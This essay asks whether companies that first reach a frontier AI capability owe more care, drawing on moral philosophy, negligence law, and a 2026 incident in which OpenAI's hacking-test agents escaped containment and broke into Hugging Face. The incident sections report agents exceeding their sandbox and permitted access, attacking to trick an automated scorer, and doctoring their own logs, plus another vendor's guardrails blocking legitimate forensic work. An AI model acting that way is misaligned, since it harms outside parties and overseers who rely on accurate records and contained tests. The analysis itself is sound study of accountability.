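# Do first movers in frontier AI carry heightened duties of care?

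## What it means to be first, and what a duty of care is

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and surgeons owe one to patients. A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that reaches a new capability before the rest is the first mover, and those that reach it later are followers. There is usually one first mover for each capability, and it can also be a state. Whether a first mover owes more care than its followers is a question of both ethics and law, and intuitions about it conflict. A first mover has more reason for caution because nobody has done the same thing before, but it also has less experience to draw on and a better excuse when things go wrong.

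### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack. The models ran as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block such work to see the models' full ability, and it had closed the test environment off from the open internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

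About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) at first said they were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported these findings in August.

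By Forlini's account, the main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed it publicly on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. An internal alert at OpenAI pointed to something unusual on July 19. On July 20, nearly a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders, and it said so publicly the next day. Someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI found this evidence, according to a Reuters report carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

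The breach caused limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on four other services. In September, OpenAI said that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, but that it had found no compromise of the Securities and Exchange Commission's systems (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

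OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind". No one was known to have run such a system before. Does that affect what OpenAI owed to Hugging Face?

The record of the weeks before the attack suggests that being first matters less than one might think. Axios reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, responders traced it to the agents, and on-call staff decided the test could go on. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he did not know why frontier companies failed to do it.

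None of that depends on who was first. OpenAI had a reason to stop the test in June because it had received an alert and controlled the test environment. A company that reached the same capability a year later and received the same alert would have had the same reason. First movers usually know about the danger, control the system, have money to spend on precautions and influence what others do. Many arguments for asking more of them rest on one of these traits, but a follower can have all four. Being first in itself means only that a company has no earlier accident to learn from. Every company that now runs a test of this kind can learn from OpenAI's accident.

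### From training to release

Making a frontier model takes several stages, and something can go wrong at each. In training, a developer runs the model through an enormous body of text until it is good at predicting what comes next, then has it attempt tasks and reinforces whatever earns a reward. This second part, called reinforcement learning, can reinforce behavior the developer doesn't want. Axios reported that during one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that in some cases the training process rewarded them for it.

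Testing overlaps with training. Developers look for dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards off, as OpenAI did in July. Staff may then use the model inside the company to write code or do research before any customer sees it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that this period of internal use can be long and that outside regulators cannot see into it. Release comes last. A developer can offer the model as an online service, which it can monitor and withdraw. It can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, but nobody can recall them afterward.

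OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a different safeguard for each stage: containment for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for release. Two months earlier, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The July incident shows why the early stages need their own duties. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty that began at release would never have applied to it.

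### Four senses of "first"

A company is first to build a capability when it has the first trained model with that capability, even if no one outside the company knows, which is often the case. The public learned of OpenAI's prototype because it got out. Being "first to build" is therefore an awkward basis for a legal duty, since a court or regulator may be unable to tell which company was first.

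A company is first to use such a model internally if it puts one to work before any other company does, in tests or in its own research. OpenAI may have been first in this sense in July. A company is first to release if it is the first to let customers or the public have the capability. Being first in this sense exposes the most people, and rivals can see what the company did. A country is first among states if its companies or agencies reach the capability before any other country's. Its government can hold that position without having built anything, because it has authority over the companies that did. The second American company to reach a capability is a follower among companies, but the United States may still be first among states.

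The first mover and the current leader can also be different companies. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes a ranking of models from May 2026, when university researchers published ExploitGym, their set of 898 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and the next model solved 54. So Anthropic led on the published scores, while OpenAI had the first publicly known break-in of this kind. The scores don't show who was ahead in July, because OpenAI's prototype was not in the comparison and may have been stronger than either model. They do show that at least two companies already had models with considerable hacking ability.

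Whether a company was first also depends on how the capability is described. An expert told Scientific American that the agent had invented no wholly new method of hacking, but that it stood out for combining several weaknesses and continuing into a live system. Exploiting software flaws was an old capability by July, though breaking into an outside company during a test, without instructions to do so, was perhaps new. Even that is uncertain. In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios, and companies may not disclose such events in the order they happened. If whichever company disclosed first had to meet a higher standard, companies would have a reason to stay silent.

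### The elements of a duty of care

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give an example that works well for taking a duty of care apart. Researchers at a company test a model by having it write a computer worm. The worm slips through a hole in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and damages them. Suppose the owner of one machine sues for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. She has to establish four things:

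- Duty: the company owed her care. In US law it did, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, customers or not.
- Breach: the company took less care than it should have, for instance by leaving open a hole that its engineers knew about.
- Causation: the failure led to her loss. Had the engineers closed the hole, the worm would have stayed inside.
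- Harm: she suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates, here a damaged machine.

The paper came out two years before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. That weakens any argument that nobody could have foreseen such an event, which matters because courts usually refuse compensation for injuries the defendant could not foresee.

A claim by Hugging Face would be stronger on some of the four elements of negligence than on others. Causation looks easy to prove because thousands of actions were logged. Breach would depend largely on the June alert and the decision to carry on. Harm is harder to prove because the general duty of care mainly protects people and property and covers other losses less fully. Hugging Face lost mainly the secrecy of some data and staff time. A negligence claim does not require malicious intent, so Delangue's statement, reported by The Record, that he sees "no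 malicious intent" on OpenAI's part would not rule one out.

The standard of care is how much care a duty requires in the circumstances. US judges sometimes determine it by weighing the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm. Some definitions combine the duty and the standard. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, abandoned in 2025, defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct", as Kierans and colleagues note. Separating the two is useful here because a first mover and a follower may owe the same duty to the same people, while the law may require different precautions from each.

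### Moral, common-law, statutory and voluntary duties

A moral duty holds whether or not anyone can enforce it. If OpenAI ought to have told the other affected services promptly, that was so even where no law required it. Common-law duties come from judges' decisions in past cases and apply by default, without new legislation. Their weakness in this field is a shortage of cases. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models.

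Statutory duties come from legislatures and tend to be more specific. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. It is doubtful that the Hugging Face break-in would count. According to the summary in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, loss-of-control incidents count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. But the agents doctored the logs of their own actions, which is closer to another category, deceptive behavior that increases catastrophic risk.

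Voluntary duties are promises companies make about their own conduct. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, commits the company to hold back a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was calling its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The framework had become outdated soonest for the most advanced systems, where a first mover would need it most. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards nonetheless already carry force in US courts, because judges can use them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

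### How a duty can be heightened

To say that first movers have a "heightened" duty can mean at least four things.

- More precaution in the same activity. After the incident OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted slower research as the price.
- Added tasks, such as testing for dangerous abilities, warning others or opening the records to outsiders. OpenAI told the maker of the flawed software about the flaw, and gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, though it asked them to examine only the week from July 7 to July 13.
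- Liability without fault, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, and admits that this doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm and not stolen data.
- A wider circle of people to whom the company owes care. Operators of nuclear plants, for example, answer for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would hold AI companies responsible for misuse in a similar way.

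An argument for one of these may not support the others. Liability without fault doesn't require any particular precaution, and a developer can fulfill a duty to warn without making a dangerous test any safer. More precaution can even hinder the people it is meant to protect. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It finished the analysis with a freely downloadable model from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

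## Moral reasons to ask more of whoever goes first

Most of the moral arguments for asking more of a first mover come from writing on other subjects, including medical trials, climate change, duties to the weak and auctions. To test any of these arguments, we can imagine two companies with the same knowledge, control, money and influence, one of which reached a capability a year before the other. If the earlier company doesn't owe more care, the argument rests on one of those four traits rather than on going first.

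### Experiments on people who did not agree to them

A company with a new cancer drug must spend years on trials before selling it. Apple faced no such demand before it sold the iPhone, although nobody knew what near-universal smartphone use would do to people. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) uses this contrast to introduce the work of Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. A technology is experimental, according to van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, if there is so little experience of operating it that nobody can judge its risks and benefits from the record. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

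1. Laboratory tests and forecasts leave some effects of an experimental technology unknown until people use it.
2. Whoever introduces it therefore exposes people to harms that nobody has yet identified, which makes the introduction an experiment on them.
3. Anyone who experiments on people must follow the principles of medical research ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly.
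4. So whoever introduces an experimental technology must follow those principles too.

Medical researchers usually respect autonomy by getting each subject's informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this can't work for technology, because nobody can list everyone it might affect, a single refusal would block it however large the benefits, and the information people would need may not exist. Instead he requires approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and he wants the people affected to be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Further conditions on his list of sixteen require experimenters to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, monitor what happens, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, and reverse or compensate for harm. All sixteen are prima facie duties, meaning they hold unless a weightier moral reason overrides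 them.

OpenAI's test in July 2026 failed several of these conditions. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and could not withdraw, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert. The incident also shows that the conditions have to apply earlier than van de Poel placed them. The condition about other ways of learning requires a developer to test in the laboratory before it experiments in society, but when agents can break out of the laboratory, the laboratory test is already an experiment on outsiders.

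Order matters more to this argument than to most of the others, because the first mover has no operating record to consult. But a follower that arrives six months later has at most six months of the first mover's record, and may have none if the first mover keeps its data private. Experience also accumulates at different speeds for different harms. Van de Poel points out that after more than fifty years of nuclear power, storing waste for up to 10,000 years is still largely untried. The duty is therefore heaviest for the first mover and weakens gradually for the companies that follow.

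The argument also assumes, less convincingly, that somebody is running the experiment. Van de Poel concedes that a social experiment has no single experimenter, since engineers, companies and governments all take part, so he adds the condition that they divide responsibilities clearly. A company testing its own agents is plainly the experimenter, but it is much harder to identify one for a chatbot's slow effects on schools or friendships.

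### Knowledge and control

Suppose you see someone slip poison into a stranger's drink at a bar. You have a duty to warn her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* uses this case to explain natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone else. You owe her the warning because she is a person. Being there and knowing about the poison only put you in a position to warn her, and anyone else in that position would have the same duty.

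Anyone who knows of a serious danger to others and can reduce it without unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so. A first mover in AI often knows of dangers in its own system and can reduce them, so it ought to. This argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't depend on the company being first. The encyclopedia treats physical distance in the same way. A bystander on a riverbank has to help a drowning swimmer because she can, and someone miles away with a button that starts a rescue machine would have to press it. Being first likewise matters because of what it lets a company know and do.

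Going first can let a company know, for a while, something that nobody else does. If only one laboratory has seen its agents defeat a common type of containment, only that laboratory can warn the others. It therefore has a duty to tell people, which lasts until they know.

The encyclopedia contrasts natural duties with special obligations, such as those a promise creates. If you promise to remind a friend that she has given up alcohol for Lent, you have a reason to speak up at the bar that a stranger there lacks. Likewise, a company that publicly promises to hold back a dangerous model owes the public that restraint because it promised, whether or not it reached the capability first.

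### Capacity and benefit

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue asked who should pay for protecting the atmosphere. He argued from principles of fairness that he thought people everywhere already accept. Two of these principles are relevant to first movers.

One reason is that people should clean up their own mess. If a party has gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent, those others may demand that it take on extra burdens at least as large as the advantage. Rich countries, for example, industrialized, kept most of the gains and spread the damage over everyone. Shue answers the objection that poor countries also benefited, for instance from medicines, by arguing that they mostly had to pay for what they received.

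The parallel argument for AI is that a first mover should carry extra burdens because it gains sales, reputation and a lead in research while outsiders bear part of the risk. This argument succeeds only where the gain came at others' expense. A first mover that has harmed nobody and put nobody at undue risk has taken no unfair advantage in Shue's sense, and a follower that has harmed people or put them at undue risk owes them as much as a first mover would. In the climate case, the countries that industrialized first have also contributed more, because they have been emitting longest. In AI, a follower with more customers and looser controls could overtake the first mover's total contribution to the risk within months.

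Shue's other principle is that when several parties must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He imagines three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year who must each give up a third. The richest keeps $6,000. The poorest keeps $600, in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. An equal rate looks fair only to someone who ignores what it leaves people with, so the rate should rise with income. (A third principle guarantees everyone a decent minimum.)

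The ability-to-pay principle can favor the first mover. If a small startup reaches a capability first and a wealthy technology company follows, the follower should contribute more to shared work on safety. Critics say that contribution rates that rise with wealth discourage effort, and the same objection could apply to extra duties on innovators. Shue accepts that this can be a real drawback, but he denies that people need the largest possible reward before they will produce anything. How much reward a developer needs is a factual question that has to be settled case by case.

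### The vulnerability of those affected

Parents owe their own children more than they owe other people's, and doctors owe their patients more than they owe strangers. Robert Goodin argued in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985) that these duties arise because children and patients are especially vulnerable to what parents and doctors choose to do, not because parents and doctors took the duties on, as is usually thought. Strangers can be vulnerable to our choices in the same way without our having promised them anything, so we have special responsibilities to them too, to the extent that they are vulnerable.

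Vulnerability in this sense always involves a particular agent and a particular threat. *The Vulnerability Principle*, on the philosophy blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, breaks it into four parts: who is vulnerable, to whom, which of their interests is at risk, and what power the other party has over it. In July, Hugging Face was vulnerable to OpenAI, the interest at risk was the security of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had the ability to contain or stop its agents. The last part determines who must act. If an airline passenger stops breathing, the duty to revive him falls on the people aboard who know how, and those who never learned may be excused.

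The arrival of followers can lighten a first mover's duty to help but not its duty to avoid doing harm. Goodin wrote that our responsibilities seem roughly proportional to how far people depend on "you (and you alone)". Ethics of Global Responsibility (2008) quotes this passage, then argues that the theory must also cover shared responsibilities. Suppose a first mover's model can find flaws in software that millions of people use. While no one else has such a model, those people depend on this company alone to report the flaws. Once five companies have one, any of them can report the flaws, so they share the duty. But outsiders still depend on the first mover to keep its own agents from doing harm, however many rivals it has.

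Goodin's main opponents are voluntarists, who hold that people acquire special responsibilities by accepting them, as in a promise or a contract. The blog's *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* sets out the dispute. It has limited importance here because a voluntarist can deny that an AI company must look for flaws in other people's software and still agree that it must keep its agents out of their servers, since that follows from the ordinary duty not to harm anyone.

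### Influence on those who copy

A company that goes first also sets an example for others. The argument from influence assumes that a company bears some responsibility for what it foreseeably leads others to do. If the first company can foresee that rivals will copy its practices, it must consider that copying as well as its own conduct.

Copying can multiply a small risk. Suppose a shortcut in testing carries a 1% chance of a serious accident. A company that considers only itself sees a risk of 1%. If four rivals copy the shortcut and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of the five companies has an accident is 1 − 0.99⁵, or nearly 5%. The first company isn't to blame for all of that risk, because each rival chose to copy, but it could have foreseen the larger figure.

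Van de Poel comes close to this argument when he requires experimenters to avoid lock-in, which occurs when one way of doing things becomes so established that people stop considering the alternatives. Early choices are the most likely to cause it. But the company that goes first is often not the one with the most influence. A company that builds a capability first and keeps it secret influences nobody, while a follower whose product becomes famous may set the pattern for the whole industry. Careful practice can spread too, so an influential company has a reason to publish its methods as well as follow them.

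### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but hardly anyone had. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well, the step is too likely to happen, because only one of them has to misjudge it.

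The unilateralist's curse takes its name from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Some bidders overestimate what an item is worth, others underestimate it, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The winner has therefore probably overpaid, at least by the other bidders' estimates. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also begins with this point.

The mathematics is simple. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that *N* companies are able to release it. Each judges the release independently and has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it. The chance that one company refrains is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. So the chance that at least one goes ahead is

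1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With five companies and a 10% chance of error each, the probability that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the harmful release happens about 41% of the time. With ten companies, it happens about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also consider errors that follow a bell curve. When the true value of the act is one standard deviation below zero, a single actor wrongly approves it about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

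The first company to release a harmful model is likely to be one that badly underestimated the harm. If a company is about to go first while others that could have done so are holding back, it has reason to suspect that it is the one making the mistake, and it should want more than its own favorable judgment before it acts.

Bostrom and colleagues turn this into a principle of conformity. People who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. The authors describe three ways to comply:

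- Share information and reasoning with the others before deciding. This may not be enough, because well-informed people still disagree, and sometimes the information is itself the danger.
- Discount your own estimate. Assume that you are the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether the act still looks worthwhile. In one version of their model, a lone actor should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it rises to a full standard deviation.
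- Keep your opinion but let the group decide, through existing laws, a majority vote or, if the parties can't communicate, a guess at how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since only one person's errors would then count.

American biologists came close to the group approach in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources. They resumed it under guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

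The 41% assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they all make the same mistakes, and the chance of a harmful release falls to 10%. A vote would not lower it further, because whenever one company wrongly approves a release, all five do. Companies that use the same benchmarks and hire from the same small pool of researchers may be closer to one judge than to five. The model also assumes that everyone wants only the common good. Commercial pressure can make all the companies lean toward release, which raises *p* for each of them and makes a vote less reliable too.

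It is also hard to say who counts as a member of the group. If rivals have not released a model because they have not managed to build one, their inaction is not evidence about whether release is wise. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies most clearly to the first release of something that several companies already have, and much less to the first company to build it. But companies that could have built it and chose not to are easy to overlook. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those now able to act can leave out people who gave up the ability because they thought using it would be a mistake. The remaining voters would then be unusually optimistic.

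Conformity can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest widening the imagined vote to include outsiders, many of whom might have supported it. They also admit that the historical record leaves it unclear whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a serious concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra boldness helped. They add that modern science rewards people for being first. Frontier AI surely does too, which makes the case for restraint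 stronger there than it was for scholars who defied the Church.

The principle also applies to a company that can block something alone. If a safety agreement takes effect only when every leading company signs, a single overly pessimistic company can block it. That company should doubt its own judgment as much as a company that wants to release a model alone should.

### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

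Predictions about what rivals would have done are often wrong. This weakens the defense that a first mover's restraint would have prevented nothing because a rival would soon have done the same thing. In the example of the five companies, if one has released the harmful model, the chance that none of the other four would have approved it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced the problem in 1939, when he realized that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion. He guessed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but at first he resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood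 that the United States would use the bomb, and he left the Manhattan Project.

Even when a company correctly predicts that a rival would have done the same thing, this is only a limited defense. If the rival would have released the same model six months later, holding back still gives people six months to fix vulnerable software. The defense also concerns whether to do something, while a duty of care is mostly about how to do it. For example, a company that leaves a test running after an alert can't excuse this by saying that another company would eventually have built hacking agents.

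Followers can make the stronger claim that someone has already done it. A follower can argue that its marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what existing tools already make possible, is small. A first mover usually can't, simply because its release comes first and so makes the capability available.

### Collingridge's dilemma

It can seem unfair to demand the most from the first company, since it knows the least about what the technology will do. A problem David Collingridge described in 1980 strengthens this objection. People can easily change a technology early on, but by the time they know what it does, changing it has become difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that change becomes difficult because people and institutions adjust to the technology and groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

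Given the dilemma, first movers can't be expected to foresee everything, but their ignorance is a reason to take a particular kind of care. A first mover knows the least and has the most freedom to change course, since few customers or other businesses yet depend on what it has built. Van de Poel therefore recommends gradual introduction, drawing on Karl Popper's case for small social reforms over sweeping ones. The company takes a limited step, watches for harm and adjusts before taking the next. For an AI model, this might mean a staged release, in which a few users get it before everyone else or a weaker version comes out first.

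Small steps work only if they reveal the danger while the company can still turn back. A company can't turn back after it publishes a model's weights, or after agents escape from an internal trial before anyone has learned how they behave.

Sometimes a first mover will take every reasonable step and still cause harm. For such cases, Shue separates punishment from responsibility. The owners of early coal-burning factories could not have known what carbon dioxide would do to the climate, so he thinks it would be unfair to charge them double or triple damages, but fair to make them pay for the damage itself. The alternative is to tell the victims, "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up", which treats them as servants. Somebody has to bear the cost, and the victim had even less say than the company did, which is a reason for the company to pay even if paying for unavoidable harm feels much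 like a punishment.

### Warned followers and worse rivals

A follower that repeats a first mover's mistake may deserve more blame than the first mover, because it had a warning and ignored it. Shue makes a similar point about industrial countries, which kept adding to global warming long after they could no longer claim ignorance.

This is right about blame, but a duty of care concerns what a company must do beforehand. The first driver on an unmapped mountain road has to go slowly because any bend might be dangerous. After she puts up a warning sign, later drivers can go faster on the straight stretches, but one who ignores the sign and crashes is more at fault than the first driver would have been. The first driver has to take more care, even though a later driver has less excuse for crashing. Later companies likewise need someone to warn them. If a first mover hides its accident, its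 followers face the same danger without warning, and it shares the responsibility for what happens to them.

A harder objection is that care takes time. If a careful company slows down, a careless one may overtake it and make the world more dangerous than if the careful company had hurried. Whether this happens depends on how the race works, but the argument also has a moral problem, because every company can tell itself that it is the responsible one. If five companies justify haste by claiming to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. A company that relies on the argument therefore needs evidence that outsiders can check, such as a record of using its lead to make systems safer.

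Even a company that has such evidence is justified in cutting only the precautions that would make it lose its lead. It has no excuse for skipping those that take little time or money, such as reading an agent's logs. The objection may show that the careful company has to choose between two ways of failing outsiders, but it doesn't show that the company owes them less. If the company does face that choice, it should tell them so and support rules that would also bind its rivals.

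### Which arguments depend on being first

The table below applies each argument to the two companies discussed earlier, which differ only in when they arrived. It shows what each argument depends on and whether a follower with the same knowledge, control, money and influence would owe as much as the first mover.

| Argument | What the duty depends on | Would the follower owe as much? |
|---|---|---|
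| Experimenting without consent (van de Poel) | How little operating experience exists | Somewhat less, if it can see the first mover's records |
| Knowledge and control | Knowing of a danger and being able to reduce it | Yes |
| Cleaning up one's own mess (Shue) | Gains made by imposing costs on others | Yes, for its own share |
| Ability to pay (Shue) | Resources | Yes |
| Vulnerability (Goodin) | How far others depend on the company | Yes, for harm by its own systems; companies share the duty to help |
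| Influence | Whether rivals copy the company | Yes |
| Unilateralist's curse (Bostrom and colleagues) | Acting while others who could act hold back | Usually not, once the first act can't be undone |

Most of the moral case for asking more of first movers rests on traits that a follower can share. Going first by itself supports a shorter list of duties: to move in small steps where no record exists, to seek outside judgment before releasing what others have held back, and to tell others what went wrong. These duties expire at different times. The duty to seek outside judgment loses most of its purpose once the capability is public and nobody can withdraw it. The duty to move in small steps weakens as experience accumulates. The duty to warn lasts until followers know what the first mover knows, so a company can end it by publishing what it has learned.

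## Negligence law and activities nobody has done before

In most negligence cases, the jury can compare the defendant with others in the same trade. If a trucking company skipped a brake inspection, other truckers can testify that they do one every month. Such evidence of industry custom gives jurors a starting point. A first mover may not yet have peers to be compared with. Abraham, in *The Trouble With Negligence*, calls cases without an existing norm "unbounded" and treats the verdict as creating the norm. California's standard instruction gives jurors little more guidance: "You must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.

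### The Hand formula

The best-known method for deciding such cases comes from a dispute over a runaway barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

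B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P is best read as how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose an AI company can spend $50 million on better containment, and an escape could do $1 trillion of damage. If the containment lowers the chance of an escape by 0.05 percentage points, it averts $500 million of expected harm and the company has to buy it. If it lowers the chance by 0.001 points, it averts $10 million and the company can leave it out.

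A company can also choose between cheaper and more expensive versions of a precaution. Each extra expense is then justified only if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, gives figures for three safety programs that protect against a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk of that catastrophe is 2% without any of the programs.

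| Program | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Extra harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

The last two columns follow from his figures. Even the final step prevents expected harm worth more than five times what it costs, so under the Hand formula a reasonable company would choose the comprehensive program.

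### When nobody knows the probability

In the containment example, the company has to take the precaution if it lowers the risk by more than 0.005 percentage points. An airline could estimate a change that small from millions of flights. A first mover has no accidents to count, and two competent engineers might in good faith give the two figures used above, which differ by a factor of 50. The outcome then depends on which estimate the jury believes. Since the injured person has to prove negligence, this uncertainty usually helps the defendant.

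But finding out the probability is itself a precaution that costs money. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the containment averts $500 million of harm and a 95% chance that it averts $10 million. The expected benefit is $34.5 million, so the company need not spend $50 million on the containment. Suppose also that a $1 million test would reveal which figure is right. If the figure is $500 million, buying the containment produces a net gain of $450 million. A 5% chance of that gain is worth $22.5 million, far more than the test costs. The company may therefore be negligent for not running the test, even though it was right not to buy the containment given what it knew.

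### Foreseeability

Courts judge a decision by what a reasonable person could have foreseen when the defendant made it, rather than by what people have learned since. Henderson (2016), in *Tort vs. Technology*, argues that this rule protects innovators more than anyone, because the hidden dangers of a new technology often appear only after many people are using it. He adds that the rule would protect them much less if judges let juries decide in nearly every case whether the defendant *should* have known of a danger.

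Foreseeability requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. OpenAI didn't have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular if it could foresee that agents trained to hack might escape and break into someone's computers. Warnings from the industry make foreseeability easier to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to find some misuse of AI foreseeable because AI companies themselves acknowledge the danger. They also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", because judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair.

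A first mover might argue that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, thinks this would defeat many negligence claims, because a court could name no precaution that the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took this view of medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended its model's dangerous behavior by calling it unpredictable. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions, which is wise, since a company that admits it released something it could not control risks punitive damages.

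His reply works when the company knew that its model might do something dangerous, even if it couldn't say what. It doesn't help someone injured by a kind of danger that nobody had reason to suspect. That person bears the loss, and such losses are most likely when a company does something for the first time.

### Special knowledge

Section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American common law that many courts follow, treats unusual skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances a jury considers when deciding whether a person used reasonable care. A geologist leading a hike who camps her group under a slope she recognizes as unstable can't defend herself by arguing that an ordinary hiker would have noticed nothing. She owes reasonable care like everyone else, but her knowledge means that reasonable care requires more of her.

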